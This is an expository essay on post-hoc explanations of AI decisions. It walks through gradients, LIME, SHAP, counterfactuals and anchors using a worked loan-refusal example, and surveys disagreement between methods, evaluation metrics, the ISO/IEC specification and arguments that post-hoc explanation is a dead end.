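# Post-hoc explanations of AI decisions: their limits, the dispute over explainable AI, and their value as evidence

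## What post-hoc explanations are and how they are made

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an AI model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training, usually because the model itself is too complex for people to understand directly. Such models now help decide who gets a loan, a university place or a job interview, and people who are turned down often want to know why. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the study of how to explain such models. Researchers in the field have produced many methods but have not agreed on a test of a good explanation. Some want people to stop using these methods for high-stakes decisions, while others want to fix them. The dispute matters because people who challenge an automated decision, or seek compensation for the harm it did, may have little evidence besides a post-hoc explanation.

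### One rejected application

Consider a woman who asks a bank for a loan. She earns £30,000 a year and owes £20,000. The bank runs both figures through a model that it trained on past customers, and the model returns a score between 0 and 1. The bank lends at 0.6 and above. She scores 0.3 and gets a refusal. (She and her figures are invented, and a real lender would use far more than two inputs.)

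The bank's staff can see the model's inputs and outputs, but the process connecting them is too complex for the staff to follow, which makes the model a black box. Small models can be black boxes too. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a deliberately small neural network on three facts about each law student, and it had 941 adjustable weights. A list of all 941 would not help a student understand why her predicted grade was low. Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the model. The working definition in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) allows for a model that its developers can follow but its users cannot.

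The applicant might ask for a local or a global explanation. A local explanation covers one decision, for example that the bank refused her because of her debts. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour across all cases. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender whose model approves everyone with an income above €100,000. A global explanation can hide opposite reasons for individual decisions. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) used a classic set of iris measurements, where the task was to tell one species from two others. Petal size mattered most overall, but one of the other species differed from the target because its petals were smaller, and the other because its petals were larger.

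The bank could also have avoided the problem by building an interpretable model, one simple enough that people can read its decision rule directly. An example is a short decision tree that refuses a loan if debts exceed half of annual income and otherwise grants it. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, likewise distinguish models whose logic is explicit by design from methods that probe a finished model from outside. The tree's rule is also its explanation, but a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and may not match it. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes.

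Five methods come up often in the debate, and all are local, meaning that they explain individual decisions. Gradients, LIME and SHAP are feature attribution methods, which give each input a number for its share in the output. Counterfactuals and anchors describe what would or would not change the decision. Feature attribution is the most common type in practice. When Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, 24 had used it, in 16 different versions.

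### Gradients

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input. Software uses the model and the applicant's figures to calculate how fast the score would change if one figure rose slightly while the other stayed the same. Suppose the result is +0.01 for each extra £1,000 of income and −0.02 for each extra £1,000 of debt. The sign and size of each slope show the direction and strength of the effect. Baehrens and colleagues proposed using this list as the explanation of a single decision.

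A slope describes only how the score responds to small changes. If her slope for income stayed constant, another £15,000 would raise her score from 0.3 to 0.45, but the model's curve may bend before then. The method also needs a smooth curve, but many lending models consist of decision trees, whose scores change in steps, and every slope on a flat step is zero. For classifiers without usable slopes, Baehrens and colleagues fitted a smooth substitute model to the original model's decisions and used the substitute's slopes.

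For images, the inputs are pixels. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the slope of a network's score for a label, such as "dog", with respect to every pixel. This takes one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that engineers use to train it. They kept the largest slope among each pixel's colour channels, ignoring its sign, to produce a saliency map that is bright where a small change would move the score most. They then used these maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition and got an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network had not been trained to locate anything. This is decent evidence that the bright pixels tend to fall on the object, but much weaker evidence about how the network arrived at the label.

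### LIME

LIME requires no access to the model's internals, only the ability to run the model many times. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, accepted that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, so they settled for one that matches the model's outputs for inputs similar to the case being explained.

For the loan applicant the procedure would go like this. Software generates thousands of made-up applicants by varying her income and debt, and runs each through the bank's model to get a score. It gives each made-up applicant a weight, high for those who resemble her and close to zero for those who do not. Then it fits a simple linear formula g to the model's scores f by making this sum as small as possible:

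sum over made-up applicants z of: weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

LIME keeps the formula g short by capping the number of inputs in it. It might return +0.009 per £1,000 of income and −0.018 per £1,000 of debt. These numbers look much like the gradient, but unlike the gradient they describe a neighbourhood whose width someone has to choose, and a different width can change them. For text, the software deletes words instead of changing figures, and for images it greys out patches.

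The method can expose faults that a classifier's accuracy does not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME's list of influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group.

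### SHAP

SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players according to what each one adds. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) start from the model's average score over all customers and divide the difference between that average and the applicant's score among the inputs.

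Say the average is 0.5. Her score is 0.3, so the gap is −0.2. The software also needs the scores for partial information. To get the score for income alone, it keeps her £30,000, pairs it with the debts of many other customers, runs each pair through the model and averages the results. Suppose that gives 0.7. The same procedure with her debt alone gives 0.4. (Strictly, Lundberg and Lee's definition calls for debts typical of people with her income. That is hard to compute, and common versions draw from all customers as if income and debt were unrelated.)

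How much income adds now depends on whether it comes first or second:

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.20 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.40 |
| Debt first | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.10 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.10 |
| Average | +0.05 | −0.25 |

Income receives +0.05 and debt −0.25, and the two sum to −0.2, exactly the gap. The general formula for the share φ of input i is:

φ(i) = sum over S of: [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

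F is the full set of inputs, S runs over every group of inputs that leaves out i (including the empty group), |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the average score when only the inputs in S take the applicant's values. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second is how much i adds to the average score when it joins the group. With two inputs the fraction is always one half, so a plain average was enough above.

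SHAP is appealing because of a uniqueness result. Lundberg and Lee consider all explanations that give each input one number and add the numbers up, and they require three properties. The baseline plus the numbers must equal the model's output. An absent input must get zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, its number must not fall. Only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME with its usual settings does not, though Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make its regression return Shapley values.

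The theorem does not establish that one number per input is the right thing to want. In the table, income raised the score by 0.20 in one order and lowered it by 0.10 in the other, presumably because £30,000 looks healthy until the debts are considered. The average, +0.05, hides this difference. A positive number for income also does not mean that she earns enough for the bank, because the comparison is with the average customer, not with the 0.6 she needed. Computation is another limit, because the number of groups doubles with each added input and passes a million at twenty inputs. In practice, software therefore estimates the values from a sample.

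### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have produced a different decision. In the standard example, from Wachter and colleagues, a bank tells a loan applicant that it refused her because her income was £30,000 and that it would have offered her the loan if her income had been £45,000.

Finding such a statement turns training inside out. Training adjusts the model's weights to fit the data; here the weights stay fixed and the software adjusts the applicant. It looks for an altered applicant x′ who minimises

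λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real applicant, f the model, y′ the score she needs and d a measure of distance between the two versions of her. The software raises λ step by step until the altered applicant's score is close enough to the target. Despite the paper's title, whoever runs this search on a neural network normally uses the model's slopes and so needs access to its insides. It is the applicant who can do without them.

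The result depends heavily on how the distance between the original and changed inputs is measured. Wachter and colleagues showed this with the law-school network by searching for the smallest change that would raise a weak student's predicted grade to the average. One student had a prior grade average of 2.7 and an entrance-exam score of 18.3. With ordinary squared distance, the search returned a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that ends at about 4. When they rescaled each input by how much students vary on it, the search returned a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1, which are at least possible. As a default, they suggest adding up the sizes of the changes, each divided by the typical spread of that input, because this tends to change only a few inputs.

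Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to an input that flips a network's label, work less well for images because that change is often invisible to people. Engineers already use nearly the same search to fool image classifiers. Wachter and colleagues concede that counterfactuals cannot yet serve as reliable explanations for images.

### Anchors

An anchor is a rule about some of a model's inputs. When the rule is met, the model's decision almost always stays the same, whatever the other inputs are. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) introduced the method in *Anchors* to fix a weakness in LIME, their earlier method, which doesn't show which other cases its formula applies to. In a film review, for example, "not" counts as positive in "not bad" and negative in "not good", so a reader who has seen the explanation for one review will easily misapply it to the other.

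The search begins with an empty rule that covers everyone. The software then tries adding conditions that are true of the applicant, one at a time. For each candidate rule, it generates cases that meet the conditions but vary in everything else, runs them through the model, and estimates the rule's precision, which is the share of these cases that get the same decision as the applicant. It keeps the best candidate and repeats until there is high statistical confidence that precision has reached a set level, 95% in the paper. Among the rules that qualify, it chooses the one with the widest coverage, which is the share of all cases to which the rule applies. The applicant might receive the rule "if income is below £40,000 and debt is above £15,000, the application is refused", with a precision of 97%.

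Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a model of 400 decision trees that predicted which loans on the Lending Club website would go bad. For one loan, the anchor was a single condition, a FICO score (the common American credit rating) of 649 or less. For scores between 649 and 699, the rule for a good loan also required a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000.

### Trust as the goal

People wanted explanations from AI long before today's black-box models. MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, used rules that doctors could read. Under one rule, a round bacterium with a negative Gram stain was probably *Neisseria*, with a strength of 0.8. Such a program could explain its conclusion by printing the chain of rules behind it. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that a summary of a system's inner workings did not give users the understanding they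 needed, and that the systems themselves broke down on real-world problems. They were replaced by machine-learning models, which performed better but left no readable chain of rules.

DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, turned the problem into a research field. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals, set the aim that users should "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The intended users were people such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to act on a software recommendation. Trust had also been the stated motive for LIME a few months earlier, on the reasoning that people will not use a model they do not trust. DARPA's aim of appropriate trust goes further, because it implies that users should distrust the model when it is wrong. Gunning and Aha therefore insist that explanations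 must be tested in experiments with people, not by a score that software can compute.

DARPA's explainable AI programme began in May 2017, with eleven teams building systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reviewed it as it ended. The programme did not formally favour post-hoc methods, as its call for proposals listed three strategies: interpretable models, more explainable neural networks, and methods that experiment on a black box from outside, such as LIME. Afroogh and colleagues argue that the programme nonetheless brought post-hoc methods into the mainstream and treated interpretable models as an afterthought. The call's assumption that the most accurate models are usually the hardest to explain may have contributed to this.

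Also in 2016, the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, and lawyers began to argue over whether it gives people a right to an explanation. This extended the audience for explanations to people affected by a system's decisions, such as loan applicants, as well as people who rely on its output, such as DARPA's analyst. Wachter and colleagues took the applicant's side and named three things an explanation might do for her: help her understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change. The second and third are now known as contestability, a person's ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed, and recourse, what a person can change to get a better decision next time.

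A single explanation can leave her with nothing to correct or change. Suppose the bank's only counterfactual concerned her age. The bank has her age right, so she has no error to point to, and she cannot change it before she applies again. To address this, Wachter and colleagues proposed giving each person several different counterfactuals, in the hope that at least one would concern something that person could correct or change.

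## Why explainable AI has no single agreed method

The bank could give the refused applicant a list of slopes, a set of Shapley values, a counterfactual or an anchor, and researchers have no agreed way to decide which she should get. There are four main reasons. Researchers define the key terms differently, and people who ask for explanations want them for different purposes. The methods also measure different things, even when their results look alike. Finally, nobody has a correct explanation to compare the results with.

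### Words without shared definitions

Some researchers use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, while others insist on a distinction. Afroogh and colleagues also found hybrids such as "interpretable explanations" and "explainable interpretations". In *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), the standards organisations ISO and IEC acknowledge this inconsistency and adopt "explainability" as an umbrella term. They define it as the property of an AI system that enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour. The definition doesn't specify who the audience is or how much they must comprehend.

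Even "black box" has two meanings, which a March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC document separates. A closed box gives outsiders only its outputs, while an opaque box uses logic that people cannot read. If a bank kept a short decision tree secret, the system would be closed but not opaque, because publishing the tree would show an applicant how the bank reached its decision. A neural network is still opaque when all its weights are public, though it is no longer closed.

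Some definitions settle in advance the dispute over whether post-hoc explanations can be faithful. Afroogh and colleagues define explainable AI as the use of a second, approximate model or an importance measure to explain a black box. They add that if the second model matched the first completely, the first would no longer be a black box. Under this definition, every explanation of a black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, whatever the experiments show. The ISO/IEC draft's definition covers any explanation built by analysing a finished model, even if people can already read the model. SHAP values for a simple linear formula would qualify, and anyone could check them against the formula. People who disagree about whether post-hoc explanations can be faithful may therefore be arguing about different sets of explanations.

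Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that feature attribution has no standard formal definition, and that nobody has specified which aspect of a LIME explanation the width of the neighbourhood is meant to control. They cite counterfactuals as a better example, because finding the smallest change that alters a decision is a precise objective. But *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024), which covers about 92,000 explanations, reports "alarmingly high" disagreement between the methods that produced them. The smallest change still depends on how distance is measured, as the law-school example showed, and different search algorithms stop at different answers. Someone with several counterfactuals to choose from could include or leave out particular inputs at will.

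### Different people, different purposes

When a bank uses a model to decide on loans, its engineers want explanations that expose faults in the model. An applicant who is refused wants to know whether she can contest the decision or what she should change. A regulator may care less about her case than about how the model treats all applicants, and a court may need to know whether her refusal was lawful. If the bank tells her that an income of £45,000 would have got her the loan, she has a target, but the regulator doesn't learn how the model treats other applicants.

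ISO and IEC list ten kinds of stakeholder, from developers and auditors to the "AI subject", but researchers do not pay them equal attention. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, respondents could name several audiences for their explanations: 61.8% named machine-learning specialists, 50% named experts in other fields, and 29.4% named non-experts, the group that would include most loan applicants. Only 8.8% mentioned compliance with regulations as a goal.

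In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman argues that the field has never properly established what an explanation is supposed to do. With Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun, she proposes that anyone who offers a new method should name a decision it is meant to improve. They start with an ideally rational decision-maker who sees all the inputs and knows how they relate to outcomes. A list of feature attributions is useless to this person, because software computes it from inputs and a prediction that the person can already use perfectly. It can only help people who use that information imperfectly. This makes a single ranking of methods unlikely, because the value of an explanation depends on what its reader already knows and tends to get wrong. For example, a method that helps doctors spot a bad prediction may not help a loan applicant.

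### One name for several measurements

Even if everyone agreed on the audience and the purpose, a mathematical problem would remain. Suppose the bank wants to tell the applicant how much her income contributed to her score. SHAP gave a contribution of +0.05. A simpler method compares her score with and without her income. Her score is 0.3 with both income and debt and 0.4 with debt alone, so her income changes it by 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. The two methods give opposite answers on whether her income helped or hurt her, even though both calculations are correct and use the same model and the same four scores.

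*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to measure an input's effect. The "pure" effect compares the input alone with the average. The "full" effect is the change when the input is added to all the others, as in the removal method. The Shapley value is a "partial" effect between the two.

| Measure | Income | Debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure effect | 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.20 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.10 | +0.10 |
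| Shapley value | +0.05 | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| Full effect | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.10 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.40 | −0.50 |

The measures differ because income and debt interact. If their separate effects added up, her score would be 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.6, and she would get the loan. Her actual score is 0.3, so the interaction lowers it by another 0.3. The pure effect leaves out this reduction, the full effect assigns all of it to each input, and the Shapley value splits it equally, assigning 0.15 to each.

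Only the Shapley values add up to the gap between her score and the average, which is a good reason to prefer them for dividing up that gap. But if she wants to know whether, given her debts, the bank's knowledge of her income hurt her, she needs the full effect, because the Shapley value has the wrong sign for that question. She can't learn from either number what to do next. The slope for income was positive, so earning more would help her. Replacing her income with those of other customers would also help, presumably because many of them earn more.

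Inputs that tend to go together cause further disagreement. To score income alone, the software has to fill in the missing debt, either from all customers or only from customers who earn £30,000. If people on her income have larger debts than most, the second approach might give 0.5 instead of 0.7. With the score for debt alone kept at 0.4 for simplicity, income then adds 0 when it comes first and −0.10 when it comes second, so its Shapley value becomes −0.05. Two versions of SHAP would therefore give opposite answers about whether her income helped.

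Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace such differences to five choices:

- what it means for an input to be absent
- which reference case the software compares the applicant with
- which path it follows from the reference to her actual figures
- which made-up cases count as similar to hers
- how it passes credit back through the layers of a network

Every method involves at least one of the five, though not necessarily all. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting results is correct is usually a badly posed question. They want researchers to report the choices along with the numbers. This would help another expert interpret the result, but the applicant would still have to accept the bank's choices.

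Herbinger and colleagues try to reduce the disagreement between measures. Their software divides the cases into groups within which interactions or correlations matter less, then explains each case relative to its own group. In one of their invented examples, an input pushes the output up for half the cases and down for the other half. Its pure effect over all cases is zero, while its full effect can be large. Once the software separates the two halves, the measures agree. For the loan applicant, this could mean comparing her only with other people who have large debts. The explanation would be more consistent, but partly because the software had changed the comparison, and she would need to be told about that change.

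### The disagreement problem

The loan example shows that defensible methods can conflict, but not how often they do. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies. Of these, 22 routinely used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They cared whether the methods picked out the same top inputs, in the same order and with the same signs, but did not expect the raw numbers to match. One described two explanations of a loan denial that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy counted towards the denial or against it.

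Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four compare the lists of most important inputs in two explanations. The first is the share of inputs that appear in both lists, and the other three count only the shared inputs that have the same rank, the same sign, or both. The remaining two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of inputs, one with a rank correlation and the other by counting the pairs of inputs that both explanations put in the same order.

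They then applied LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient-based methods to models that classified criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. On a neural network that used seven facts about each defendant, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. For news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored whole segments of an image (a rank correlation of 0.90), but two gradient methods that scored single pixels were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

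Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models may lead different methods to "differently false" explanations. Disagreement on the neural networks was similar to or stronger than on logistic regression, a much simpler model. But the results also fit the idea that the methods measure different things. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over slightly altered copies of the input. Two methods that multiply slopes by the size of the input, or by its distance from a reference, also agreed strongly with each other, but agreement between the two groups was consistently weaker. Both causes may contribute, and the experiment could not separate them without knowing the true explanation.

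A second group of 25 people, about half of them from the first, then chose between conflicting explanations of the defendant model. When they saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP 66.7% of the time it was offered and one of the gradient methods only 7%. Some cited a method's theory or publication date, and some said that SHAP and LIME were the usual tools for tabular data. About a third of the reasons were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is a poor way to find faults, because an engineer who expected a newsgroup classifier to rely on religious words would have rejected the LIME explanation that showed it relied on "Posting".

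The study's most quoted figure is that 86% of practitioners either relied on ad hoc rules or did not know how to resolve disagreements. This is suggestive at best, because it represents 12 of the 14 participants who said they had met the problem in their own work. Participants were also shown pairs of explanations selected for strong disagreement, so their answers are weak evidence of how often practitioners see such conflicts. The measurements on the models are much stronger evidence.

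Explanations can differ between models as well as between methods. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) compared models across 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictive behaviour can have substantially different attributions. Models of the same type, such as two tree-based models, tended to agree, but tree-based and linear models agreed much less. This is not necessarily a fault in the attributions, because two models can reach the same answers by different calculations, and faithful explanations should then differ. But the applicant's explanation may depend on which type of model the bank chose, even if every type would have refused her.

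Someone who receives an explanation of an AI decision is unlikely to find out if another method contradicts it. According to *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations*, applications in fields such as healthcare and education tend to rely on a single explainer. Data scientists can see a conflict because they can run several methods and compare the results.

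### No correct explanation to compare with

A bank can check its model's predictions by seeing which customers repay, but it has no record of the true reasons for a score to check an explanation against. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, and a method can pass one test and fail another. Moshkovitz and colleagues list three common kinds of faithfulness test. The first scrambles the model's weights to see whether the explanation changes. The second alters the inputs that the explanation ranks highly to see whether the output changes. The third removes those inputs, retrains the model and measures how much worse it performs.

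The choice of test can also determine in advance which explanation method passes. Suppose the bank tests explanations of the applicant's score by removing one input at a time. The full effect will pass because it is the change that the test measures. SHAP will fail on income because it gives income a value of +0.05, which suggests that removing income should lower her score, but the score rises from 0.3 to 0.4. If the bank instead requires the values to add up to the difference between her score and the average, SHAP will pass and the full effect will fail, with a total of −0.50 instead of −0.20.

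Researchers can test explanation methods on models built so that the correct explanation is known. Herbinger and colleagues note that different explanations agree when a model's inputs neither interact nor depend on each other. But people most need post-hoc explanations for models whose inputs do interact or depend on each other, and a method's success on an easy model is weak evidence that it will work on a hard one.

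The number of tests has grown along with the number of explanation methods. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations. After merging similar metrics, they still had 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use. Metrics with the same aim can also conflict, as the title of *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, a comparison on tabular data, indicates. A developer who wants to show that a method works can therefore choose from many tests.

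Explainable AI has no clear measure of success, so a new method can join the older ones without replacing any of them. One might hope that good methods will win out as the field matures, since deep learning made progress long before it had much theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who want researchers to settle goals and tests before adding methods, reply that deep learning did have a clear measure, because anyone could see whether predictions improved.

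### How researchers and practitioners cope

Moshkovitz and colleagues tried to measure the state of the field with two surveys. For the first, a language model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. It found that:

- 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution
- 56% claimed to test faithfulness
- 17% proposed a new metric
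- 11% gave a formal definition of what they were trying to achieve
- 11% included a study with users

These figures describe what papers claim, not whether the claims are true. The team checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them, or 88%, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. A 12% error rate would hardly affect the finding that most papers propose new methods, but it would be as large as the two figures of 11%. Those are better read as "few" than as exact shares. Only about a quarter of the surveyed papers were mainly about post-hoc explanations of black boxes, and about half were about models that are interpretable by construction. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

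The other survey covered the 34 researchers and practitioners already mentioned. Across all types of explanation, they named 40 methods, including the 16 versions of feature attribution. Of the respondents, 52.9% chose a method because it was easy to use or well documented, 47.1% because it was popular, and 29.4% because rigorous research supported it. When asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Nearly a quarter had not checked whether their explanations were correct.

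Yet 76.5% of respondents said that explanations had helped them at least moderately. They may be right, since an explanation can lead an engineer to a fault that can then be confirmed by other means. But people who like these tools may have been more willing to answer, and people who cannot check an explanation cannot easily judge how much it helped. The group was also small, and 70.6% worked in academia, so the survey provides little evidence of how banks or hospitals choose their methods.

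### What the technical standard settles

Standards bodies could in principle end some of this confusion by choosing a method for everyone. In September 2025, ISO/IEC published a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard. It defines vocabulary and provides a scheme for describing explanations by properties such as completeness, depth and the expertise of the audience. It also lists technical approaches, including post-hoc methods and inherently interpretable models, with guidance on where each applies.

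ISO and IEC call their taxonomy and list of approaches non-exhaustive, and say organisations can use the approaches to comply with regulations. The specification has a clause on evaluating explanations and an annex on their limitations, which in the March 2025 draft covered confirmation bias, over-interpretation and explanations that are too persuasive. The specification should help a bank describe what it has done and think about who its explanations are for, but it does not establish one method as the right one. Two lenders could consult it, choose different feature attribution methods, and give the same applicant opposite accounts of how her income affected the decision.

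## The case that post-hoc explanation is a dead end

Some researchers think better methods and tests can't fix explainable AI, because its aim of explaining black boxes to the people who use them is mistaken. Afroogh and colleagues, a group of 49 researchers from universities and technology companies, argue this at length. They want expert communities to test and certify AI systems instead of offering users explanations that may not match the model.

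They take user trust, DARPA's goal, as the purpose of the field, and they object only to post-hoc explanations meant to build that trust or help people contest decisions. They don't object to interpretable models, and they accept that LIME, SHAP and gradients help developers find faults. An engineer would be using LIME properly to learn that a newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", but a bank would be misusing it by sending a refused applicant LIME's numbers as the reasons for her refusal.

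### Why a faithful explanation would be redundant

The definition of explainable AI that Afroogh and colleagues use already implies that no explanation of a black box can be known to be faithful. They also give a formal argument, which treats the explanation as a second model:

1. If the second model matches the first completely, both are readable and the explanation is unnecessary.
2. If the match is incomplete, people don't know how the two models are related, so they need a third model to explain the relation.
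3. The third model either matches completely, which makes everything readable again, or needs a fourth, and so on without end.

They conclude that the approach is self-defeating either way. They compare the result to Russell's paradox, the contradiction in set theory about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves.

The argument is weakest where it moves from an incomplete match to the need for a third model. The bank can check an explanation by running the model, so it doesn't need another explanation. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Running the model once with that income and her actual debt will show whether this is true. If the score is 0.6 or more, the statement is exactly right about the model, even though it reproduces almost none of the model's workings and leaves the model as hard to understand as before.

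Afroogh and colleagues could answer that their formal argument defines a faithful explanation as one that resembles the model's internal process, and a counterfactual describes only inputs and outputs. Someone who wants to know how the model arrived at 0.3 can fairly ask for that resemblance, but lacking it makes the counterfactual incomplete, not false. Their glossary also defines faithfulness as a matter of degree, which is hard to reconcile with an argument that allows only complete matches and failures.

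A remaining, more practical worry is that an approximation such as LIME's formula will be wrong for some people, and the person who receives it usually can't tell whether it is wrong for her. Afroogh and colleagues add that approximations tend to be least accurate near the model's decision boundary, where cases are close and people most want an explanation. An applicant who scored 0.59 is near that boundary, and she can't run the bank's model to check the explanation. The worry applies much less to a counterfactual that an independent auditor has tested on the model.

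### Deep explanations and simple ones

If the bank tried to describe the model's whole process, it would face what Afroogh and colleagues call the deep-superficial paradox. Most people can't understand a deep explanation, which follows the computation closely. A superficial one, such as a bar chart of the most important inputs, is easy to understand because it omits or distorts most of what the model does. Readers may then think they understand the model when they don't. On this view, no explanation of a complex model can be both accurate and understandable.

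The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wants interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, gives the example of an explanation method that was applied to a photograph of a dog. It produced almost the same picture to explain why the photograph might be a "husky" as to explain why it might be a "flute". Even if both pictures marked the right pixels, they could not show why those pixels favoured one label over the other. Similarly, a map that highlights a lesion on a mammogram does not help a radiologist who has already found the lesion and must decide whether to biopsy it.

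These explanations leave out too much for the job, but leaving something out is different from getting it wrong, and the paradox depends on treating the two as the same fault. The statement "With no debts, you would have got the loan" can be short, clear and true of the model. It does harm if the applicant thinks it is complete and never asks how the bank treated her income. The paradox is therefore a serious problem for anyone who wants a full account of the model, and a smaller one for someone with a specific question. How much a short explanation must leave out is partly a mathematical question, and researchers have proved theorems about particular methods.

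### Mistaking the model for the world

Afroogh and colleagues argue that even a faithful and clear explanation can mislead. A post-hoc explanation describes how a model gets from inputs to outputs, but the model learned from correlations, which need not reflect causes. Doctors and lenders want to know about diseases and defaults, and words like "reasons" and "decision factors" encourage them to read causes into the explanation.

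They give the example of age in a loan model. Suppose savings rise with age, and the borrowers who default are those with low savings for their age. A good model would use age to adjust savings, so a feature attribution could give age a large share of the score even if old and young borrowers default equally often. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. The explanation would describe the model correctly, but a lender who concluded from it that age affects default would be wrong.

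Another of their cases is less convincing. Researchers used BERT, a language model, to assign protocols for neuroradiology scans, and made heatmaps of the words that most influenced its choices. Performance fell sharply when they removed those words, but experts found that the maps often missed the clinically decisive terms and highlighted generic ones. Afroogh and colleagues say that the maps frequently misrepresented the model's reasoning. But the model may have relied on generic words, in which case the maps exposed a fault in the model. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that the model, the maps or the removal test could be to blame, and complain that it is hard to tell which. They are right, but the fall in performance is still evidence that the maps were at least partly faithful.

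The confusion also matters more to some people than to others. A refused applicant has good reason to ask about the model, because the model produced the refusal. Clinicians need to know about the patient, but *Causality in Explainable AI*, from the British healthcare AI research hub CHAI, points out that they are used to fine distinctions. Once they know that an explanation describes the model, they can decide for themselves how useful it is.

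### False hope in medicine

Medical researchers had already made a similar case in 2021, when Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam published an article on the "false hope" of explainable AI in healthcare. (Ghassemi is also one of the 49 authors, so the two papers are not independent.) *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises the article's view: explanations can help people who look at many cases together, but not a doctor with one patient, who often can't tell whether a single explanation is sensible and has to fall back on intuition. Babic and colleagues, also writing in 2021, in *Science*, called the result "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

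Cinà and colleagues reply that the problem mostly concerns images. If a map highlights a kidney, the doctor doesn't know whether the model recognised a kidney or something else in the same place. But if an explanation of a health record lists body mass index and glucose, the doctor knows what those mean and can judge whether they are sensible grounds for the prediction. This is a good answer to the claim that single explanations are meaningless, but the model may still have used something other than the sensible-looking factors on the list.

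### Testing instead of explaining

Testing may be able to show a doctor that a prediction is right even when an explanation can't. Afroogh and colleagues point to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which clinical testing showed to work and people have used safely for decades, although scientists do not fully understand how it works. Patients rely on it because they trust doctors and pharmacists, and users who trust experts could likewise rely on AI systems that those experts trust.

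They call this Interactive AI. Experts would help choose the training data and give the system continuous feedback. They would also agree on tests for each field, certify performance under stated conditions, keep audit trails and challenge outputs. The paper gives no worked example, but the process might work as follows for the bank's model. A panel of credit specialists, statisticians and consumer advocates sets acceptable error rates. It runs the model on past applications not used in training, compares the predictions with actual repayments, and repeats the comparison for different age groups, regions and incomes. The certificate lists the error rates and the customers they apply to, and the panel withdraws it if later audits find more errors. The refused applicant learns that a certified model assessed her, but not why her application was refused.

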